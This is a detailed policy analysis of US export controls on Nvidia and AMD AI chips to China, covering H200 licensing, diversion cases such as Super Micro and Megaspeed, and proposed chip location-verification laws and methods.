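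On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of two much stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out by switching to case-by-case review, effective January 15, 2026. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a press release from the bureau that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

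### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824. The 16-bit calculation for AMD's chip and for Nvidia's newer B200 is:

MI325X: 1,307 × 16 = 20,912

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Case-by-case review? |
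|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent, so BIS evidently set the limit to fit AMD's chip. The B200 fails both tests, and Nvidia would have to cut its arithmetic performance by more than 40 percent to meet the TPP limit.

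The rule covers only models that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia couldn't easily design a special chip to fit these limits, the way it had with the A800 and H20.

### What the exporter has to certify

The exporter must also certify, with supporting data, that:

- the exports will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users
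- the total TPP of the model shipped to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before export
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited party will have remote access to them
- the Chinese buyer has know-your-customer procedures and physical security, which the exporter must describe to BIS
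- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees

The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If it leaves out the certification, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

The volume cap compares a company's total exports of a chip with its total shipments of that chip to American users since launch, so a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. The allowance also stops growing once Americans switch to newer chips.

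The rule's supply condition borrows from the GAIN AI Act, but it gives American buyers no public notice and no right to take over an order. Instead, the seller assures BIS that American buyers will not wait longer. As written, this promise is demanding, because a late order for a Blackwell chip could count against a sale of H200s. How demanding it is in practice depends largely on what BIS accepts as a normal lead time. In November 2026 Nvidia was telling investors that it had a backlog of demand for its newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

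The laboratory has to be American, with no stake in the sale, and may test a sample from each batch. It can establish that the chips are H200s because it has the hardware in front of it. The checks on remote access are weaker because they rely on a Chinese cloud company to screen its own customers after the chips have left. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It also expected the policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and only 28 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application.

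### Why the chips have to pass through the United States

The new policy on H200 sales to China applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chip if it is shipped from another country or transferred within China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a direct shipment from there to a Chinese customer would still face a presumption of denial.

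Routing every chip through the United States lets an American laboratory test it and customs officers tax it. The US Constitution bars taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the country. The tariff has the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The rule presumes denial for shipments from other countries, so a dealer in Malaysia can't lawfully resell its H200s to China on the easier terms.

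BIS also kept the headquarters test, so Tencent faces a presumption of denial for H200s in a Singapore data center, even though it can get case-by-case review for the same chips installed in Shenzhen.

### How many chips BIS approved

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publicly release licensing records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026.

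Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that volume of exports equals at least 880,000 H100s, more than 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years. Exports on that scale stay within the volume cap only if Nvidia and AMD together have shipped about 1.8 million chips of the same models to American users.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

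The rule bars military users, but it uses the export regulations' definitions, which a company on the Pentagon's list doesn't automatically meet. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

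### Beijing's own licensing system

In practice, Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as an American license. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks was already saying China was "rejecting" the H200 when BIS posted its rule. In January the Chinese government agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips. But by May Nvidia had not delivered any, although about ten Chinese companies had American clearance. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

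One reason was to protect the market for Chinese chips. Another was Beijing's fear of hidden vulnerabilities. The American terms made that fear worse because every H200 had to pass through the United States before it reached China, for an inspection meant to reassure American officials.

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up that summer, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, after China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved the purchases one by one. Their combined total was about 5 percent of the 400,000 or more that the two companies and Alibaba had permission to buy.

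Regulators told companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. But Hong Kong can't run them. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need:

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 125 megawatts

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong's 47 data centers have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts and that a large new cluster is not due until 2029. With so little capacity available, companies allowed to use the chips in Hong Kong could, in practice, mostly just store them there.

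Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Running them all would take 750 megawatts. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

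| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 (H200 and MI325X) | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS in the same period (H200 and MI325X) | 879,868 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, early November 2026 (H200) | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies, early November 2026 (H200) | About 10,000 |

Nobody has published a total for deliveries. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, a price that is my rough assumption from server prices a year earlier.

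The true number is lower if other products made up part of the revenue, which is possible according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Either way, Nvidia can't have booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales in that quarter, since 600,000 chips at the same price would have brought in $18 billion.

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s or related chips to China. She gave no reason. The halt doesn't affect the chips already in Hong Kong, which Beijing could still let in.

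### Dependence or relief from a shortage

Supporters of the sales wanted to keep Chinese companies tied to Nvidia's hardware and software, and buying its chips instead of Huawei's. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

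The case against selling rests on Chinese developers' shortage of compute. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed as authentic, its founder Liang Wenfeng said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, got 16,000, and expected the shortage to last around three years. Huawei could make only about 750,000 chips that year for all Chinese AI companies combined. BIS had approved more than that in six months, and the H200 is better suited to training than Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's.

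The size of a license affects how quickly a buyer could train a frontier model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H200s would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for such a model. Tencent's full 150,000 would take about 20 days.

So far the outcome favors the critics. The Chinese government let in H200s mainly for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. This eased the shortage somewhat while avoiding most of the dependence on American chips, and Beijing's restrictions still gave Huawei a protected market. American policy deserves little credit for how small the relief was, because BIS had approved many times more chips than China let in.

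Some evidence still supports Huang's side. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's hardware, although Beijing's restrictions must have pushed up the price too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also reportedly placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. Larger H200 imports might have slowed the move to Huawei. But the policy depended on Beijing's cooperation, which the H20 episode had already given good reason to doubt.

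### How Congress could review a license

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say before BIS approves such sales. It copies the process for major foreign arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

Under the House bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing, for example, 150,000 H200s for Tencent, and Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. A president whose administration wants the chip sale would probably veto the resolution, and Congress would then need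 two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

The notice may therefore matter more than the power to block. With it, lawmakers would have heard about Tencent's chips a month before the approval, in time to hold a hearing or press the Commerce Department to attach conditions. Instead, the public got the figures about six months after the last approval.

The activist Laura Loomer objected that the bill "hands veto power to Congress" and that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" sales to China. The review process lets Congress stop a license but not grant one, so she is wrong about greenlighting sales. She is closer to right about the veto power, though the president's own veto makes it much weaker than it sounds. Sacks endorsed a post that said the bill was meant to limit Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China if he liked, but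 that he advised the opposite.

A proposed Senate amendment to the defense bill went further and, as of November 23, included a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries. To sell those chips, an administration would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas under the House bill's review process it would need only enough votes to sustain a veto.

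## Diversion through other countries, and the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases

H200 licensing records cover only chips that someone asked permission to sell. Other chips reach China by diversion, in which a buyer in a third country orders them, often with paperwork that looks in order, and sends them on. Two cases have shaped the American debate about diversion. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. The US government has also been investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, since 2024, but has not announced any charges against it.

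### How a chip changes hands

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them and others to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which typically put eight in each server. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some servers go straight to a data center, while others go to one of a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

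Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur buys servers from a distributor and sells them to a company in Shenzhen without a license. The reseller has broken American law even though it is a Malaysian company selling goods it owns, because the EAR still apply to the chips after each sale. Nvidia, the server maker and the distributor are not responsible for the resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

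Knowledge here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. If an order raises what BIS calls a red flag, such as a new company with no data center wanting 2,000 chips, the seller must ask questions before shipping. But a seller that asks sensible questions and gets a convincing lie has a good defense. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to respond to red flags in their own orders, and much less reason to check for diversion two or three sales later.

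The reseller is the easiest party to blame but the hardest to investigate and prosecute. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case usually depends on another country arresting and extraditing someone. Investigators may also need that country's help to see the company's records. Singapore's police, for example, say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though they also say Singapore does not condone businesses using the country to evade those controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*.

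### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of the banned chips smuggled into China. According to the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, the New York Times in October 2025 cited experts who thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because such estimates depend on press reports, market evidence and a good deal of judgment.

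Criminal cases provide a rough check. They give values in dollars, which can be turned into chips by assuming that an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, roughly the price of an H200 server in China in late 2025:

$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 × 8 ≈ 67,000 chips

| Case | Alleged value | Approximate number of chips | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | 4,300 | Owner pleaded guilty |
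| California executive | Over $300 million | 8,000 | Arrested |
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion | 67,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |

These three cases involve about 80,000 chips. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the Super Micro servers contained B200s, which cost more. Prosecutors presumably find only part of the trade, so a total in the hundreds of thousands since 2022 is plausible, but these cases aren't enough to prove it. Even 50,000 chips from the alleged Super Micro scheme would be more than twice the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent together had legally received by August 2026.

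The Texas case was the first conviction for AI chip diversion, according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Alan Hao Hsu used a shell company, rather than an elaborate foreign company, to buy H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, and the shipping papers described the chips as something else. More than $50 million for the scheme came from companies and individuals with ties to China. The authorities seized some of the chips before they left.

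### The Super Micro indictment

The Super Micro case is much larger. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and was on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom they call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said their alleged conduct broke company policy. The company accounts for about 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*.

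Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company, called only "Company-1" in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then through brokers to buyers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

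Like most buyers in Southeast Asia at the time, Company-1 did not need a license, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have required one from mid-May 2025. When the government announced the rule that January, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers, a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

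If the message is authentic, it is some of the best evidence that a worldwide license requirement would have hindered smuggling, because the people accused of running the scheme apparently thought it would. It also shows a drawback of announcing a rule four months before it applies.

According to the indictment, Sun helped set up thousands of non-working replica servers in a warehouse to fool a Commerce Department inspection. The replicas were labeled to look like the machines that had already gone to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer who came to check. One of the defendants also posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

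Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors should make sure the equipment works, look for signs of tampering with the labels and check everyone's identity against a list the company supplies in advance. They also point out that the license applications and export filings inspectors rely on show what a seller has shipped to a site over time, but not what should be there today. BIS's validated end user program, now abolished, did require data centers to keep inventories.

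Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for November 2, 2026. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a scheme, but the cases against Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and so is most of what prosecutors say about who knew what.

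Taiwan has indicted nine more people over the smuggling of Nvidia's B300 chips. Singapore is investigating whether server buyers made false declarations, and its home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

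### Megaspeed's business and the first suspicions

Megaspeed is a harder case because much of what it is known to have done may have been legal. It began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It later separated from 7Road. Though little known in the industry, it committed in 2024 to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia products over the following year. The Associated Press has since put its purchases at more than $4 billion.

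Megaspeed put chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently for customers in China who used them over the internet. As BIS then explained the rules, a Singaporean company could do this without a license. Alibaba is reportedly one of Megaspeed's largest customers.

Sending the chips to China would have made the business illegal. So would having a Chinese ultimate parent, because Megaspeed would then have failed the headquarters test. In 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

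A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in September 2024 because of the size of the company's purchases. Three people familiar with the inspections told the New York Times that officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, since someone could easily ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. The officials suspected that some chips had already reached China but had no conclusive evidence. BIS passed its concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

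### From a records request to a criminal investigation

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a chronology of the Megaspeed investigation on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and the agents interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't say which rules Megaspeed may have broken or which products were involved.

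IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* summarizes a New York Times account in which the handover was less orderly. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked BIS investigators for a meeting and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission to contact them. The investigators refused. Some feared the contact could compromise the case, because they had not ruled out investigating Nvidia itself. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Some officials thought the pause delayed efforts to stop shipments, but the newspaper did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision. Kessler had told the investigators to follow the regulations, and a person familiar with the Commerce investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

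It is also unclear how much Nvidia's decision not to sell to Megaspeed achieved. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Some may have come through other sellers and some directly from Nvidia. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the department that first investigated Megaspeed knew the company was still getting chips while under criminal investigation.

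Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry had no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, but sending a chip to China can break American law without breaking Malaysian law.

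### The dispute over the Entity List

BIS could have restricted Megaspeed by adding it to the Entity List, without waiting for a criminal case. According to sources quoted in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials had urged this since the fall of 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. When others raised the matter with Kessler, he reportedly replied, "That's a decision for the secretary."

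On November 5, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. The Commerce Department says the conversation never happened. But Bessent made the disagreement public eight days later, when he told CNBC that his deputy had been pushing for months to have Megaspeed listed. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Financial Express article *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

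A committee chaired by Commerce formally decides who goes on the list, with State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury taking part. A majority can add a company, so Commerce has no formal veto. In practice, Commerce runs the process and publishes the result, and it had not added a company in more than a year.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after press reports about his private life, including a relationship with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in 2025. The reports mattered for export control because Nvidia is expected to vet its own customers, and they raised the question of whether it had vetted Megaspeed impartially. No investigation has yet answered that question. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23 and says it has set up a committee to monitor its compliance with export controls.

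On the same day, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports. Because the standard was risk, BIS did not have to prove that any chip had reached China. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba says the listing was a mistake and that it has never diverted controlled chips.

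Chris McGuire, the former US official, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends American authority over foreign-made products, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the foreign-direct product rule for AI chips already covers the most powerful ones worldwide. That seems right, and applications to sell those chips to Megaspeed now face a presumption of denial, so McGuire's objection applies mainly to weaker chips made abroad.

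A more general problem is that BIS had to list all seven companies by name, so their owners can register others. In September 2025 it issued a rule that would have automatically restricted certain affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade war truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

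### Penalties, staff and budget

Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. The Department of Justice says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the same statement, the department claims that Commerce's monetary penalties have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no dollar amounts. That figure is weak evidence about AI chip enforcement because it covers all export control cases, and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase.

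How much these penalties deter smugglers depends on the chance of being caught, and BIS is small for the job. In fiscal 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and between 500 and 600 employees to oversee all controlled products, including chips. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully make up the shortfall in resources, and they criticize the agency's outdated technology.

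The requested budget would equal about 20 cents for every $100 of Nvidia's sales, which were about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Prosecutors say servers worth more than that entire budget went to China in three weeks of 2025.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want exporters and independent auditors to do much of the checking. For example, an exporter can search company records for a hidden Chinese owner before it ships, and an auditor can review whether it did so properly. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, but it has no system for doing so yet. Exporters also have a financial incentive not to look hard for reasons to turn down a large order. Auditors would help only if exporters could not choose the most lenient one.

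### What a license requirement would have changed

Under a default-deny rule, Company-1 would have had to explain itself to BIS before receiving its first server. It could have lied on the application, since people willing to fill a warehouse with replicas would also be willing to lie on a form, and Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness on their own. But BIS would still have known in advance that an obscure company wanted billions of dollars' worth of servers, and could have asked to see the data center and the power contract before approving any more. As it was, the alleged scheme had been running for about two years by the time of the staged inspection.

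Paperwork is much less useful after delivery, because even if the application was truthful, the chips can be moved months later. Some lawmakers therefore want the chips to report their location.

The Megaspeed case shows another advantage of default-deny. A company that isn't on a list can keep buying while officials disagree about it. Treasury, State and Defense wanted to restrict Megaspeed, but Commerce did not act, so the company went unrestricted for about a year. If sales to Malaysia had already required a license, the same disagreement would have kept the chips out until officials approved them. Commerce still makes the decision under the license requirement that took effect on November 19, and if Nvidia is right, Commerce had already agreed to the shipments.

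## The Chip Security Act and ways to check where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would give BIS a routine way to check where exported AI chips are. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, two days after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-led it, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored a Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. As of December 4, 2026, the act was due to be included in the annual defense bill along with the AI OVERWATCH Act.

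### What the bill would require

The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require a "chip security mechanism" that verifies the location of every controlled AI chip sent abroad, including chips inside servers. The requirement would apply to every foreign destination, Britain as well as Malaysia.

The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. Nobody can design and manufacture a new chip in 180 days, so companies would have to use existing chip features.

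The bill would also require a company with a license or other authorization to export AI chips to tell BIS promptly if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering, including attempts to fake its location. On a plain reading, this requirement would not have covered a seller whose customer needed no license, like the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro indictment.

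Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. It would also have a year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing or to change how a smuggled chip works. Within two years of finishing the study, it would have to require any mechanisms it found appropriate. That deadline may be too soon for the most ambitious ones. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely.

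### From committee to the defense bill

Huizenga's later drafts in the US House of Representatives were more flexible. A July 2025 draft would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certifications from American companies that still controlled their chips. An August draft extended the deadline to a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Huizenga said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill supported President Trump's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical advice. But the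 administration had still not endorsed the bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The opposition came mainly from the technology industry. A group that includes Nvidia had said tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. Huizenga's June 2026 version for the defense bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), partly addresses that objection because it begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a public consultation.

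In July, Senate leaders decided to add three chip bills to their version of the defense bill, according to a news report reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Besides the Chip Security Act, the package contained:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful to China for at least 18 months
- the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and have the United States impose its own controls on foreign suppliers after a period of negotiation

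The House version of the defense bill had no comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff notes. Negotiators could therefore have dropped all three, as they had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but the package survived. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed on December 3. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed little. One change lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, which an earlier version would have banned outright.

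Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. Leaders had not released the final text by December 4. Eastland expects it to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad. If so, an exporter might be able to comply by having someone count the chips, depending on which methods Commerce accepts.

### Timing a chip's reply

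The cheapest way to check many chips continuously is to send each one a message and time the reply. The chip holds a secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server uses the public key to confirm that the reply came from the right chip, and records how long the exchange took. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

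Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers from the server:

200 × 1 ÷ 2 = 100 km

The chip is usually much closer than its reply time suggests, because cables rarely run straight and the chip and network equipment take time to process signals. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, though a slow one might only mean a bad connection.

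Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just over the border in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds, however good its connection. The server could allow up to 5 milliseconds for a reply, and a chip in Shenzhen would still fail the check.

Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is harder, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometers away. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within one millisecond cannot be in China, but one that takes two milliseconds could be. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

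Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about half an hour of Nvidia's sales.

### How to fool the check, and what it misses

The check depends on the secret key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer for a chip running in Shenzhen. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. But the evidence helps only if someone later examines the chip.

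Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could manipulate the delay. Sending the reply by a roundabout route makes a chip seem farther away, which doesn't help a smuggler who has to prove that it is close. A fast private cable is a bigger problem because it makes the chip seem too near if the server estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. The server can avoid this mistake by assuming the fastest possible connection. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so a cautious server would allow 150 kilometers for a one-millisecond round trip instead of 100.

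The servers have to be trustworthy too, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers run them, with more servers near places where diversion is likely. BIS would then rely on measurements from a company that could lose sales if its customers fail the check.

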